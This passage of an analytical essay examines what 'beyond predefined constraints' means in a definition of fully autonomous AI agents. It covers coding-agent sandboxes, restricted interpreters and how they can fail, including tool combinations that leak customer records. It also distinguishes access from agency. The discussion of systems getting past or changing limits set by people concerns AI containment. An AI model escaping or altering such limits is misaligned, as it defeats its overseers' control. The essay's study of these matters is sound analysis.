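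The text of Mitchell and colleagues' paper defines fully autonomous agents more narrowly than the table does, as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Most coding products run within such constraints, at least by design. Google Cloud's sandboxes isolate the code from everything else. According to Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, the default interpreter for the company's own code agents imports only packages on a list that the user supplies, limits the number of operations and refuses any operation that isn't defined in advance. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) calls coding agents "semi-autonomous" and lists the ability to hand tasks to human reviewers as one of their defining properties. When an agent submits a pull request, someone else normally decides whether to accept the change.

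The definition therefore depends mostly on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", which has at least three possible meanings. If it means that a system has no constraints at all, no product qualifies, because every computer has limited memory and some set of permissions. If it means that the code can do things its developers didn't foresee, nearly every coding product qualifies. The most useful reading is that the system can get past or change the limits people have set. Whether a product can do this depends on how well those limits work, which an observer can't tell from the fact that the model writes code.

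Limits can also fail even when the code does only what the user allowed. Hugging Face gives the example of a user who permits a harmless image-processing package. The generated code could then save thousands of images and fill the hard drive. Hugging Face's reference page *Python code executors* warns that the default interpreter "is not a security sandbox" and recommends running untrusted code on a separate system.

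Mitchell and colleagues argue that the first four levels are easier to secure, because developers control the code that an agent can access and can, for example, block communication with third parties. A sandbox without a network connection blocks that communication at the fifth level too. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that supplied tools can be harmful in combination. A shop might have good uses for a tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email, but together they are enough to leak the records. The remaining difference is that a developer can read ten supplied functions before a run but can't read every program that a model might write, so the safety of generated code has to come from limits that hold for any program the model writes.

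That is a good reason for concern about risk, but it is not a measure of agency. In its security guidance, Hugging Face writes that code agents arguably give a language model "much higher agency" on the user's system, where "agency" seems to mean access. Agency in the sense of pursuing goals doesn't require much access, and access doesn't require agency. A prisoner has almost no control over what she is able to do, but she still plans and acts for reasons. A faulty maintenance program with full access to a shop's computers could write and run scripts that delete every record of sales without pursuing any goal. Putting the shop's coding system in a tighter sandbox would reduce the risk, but it wouldn't change the model's reasons for writing a tool, if it has any.
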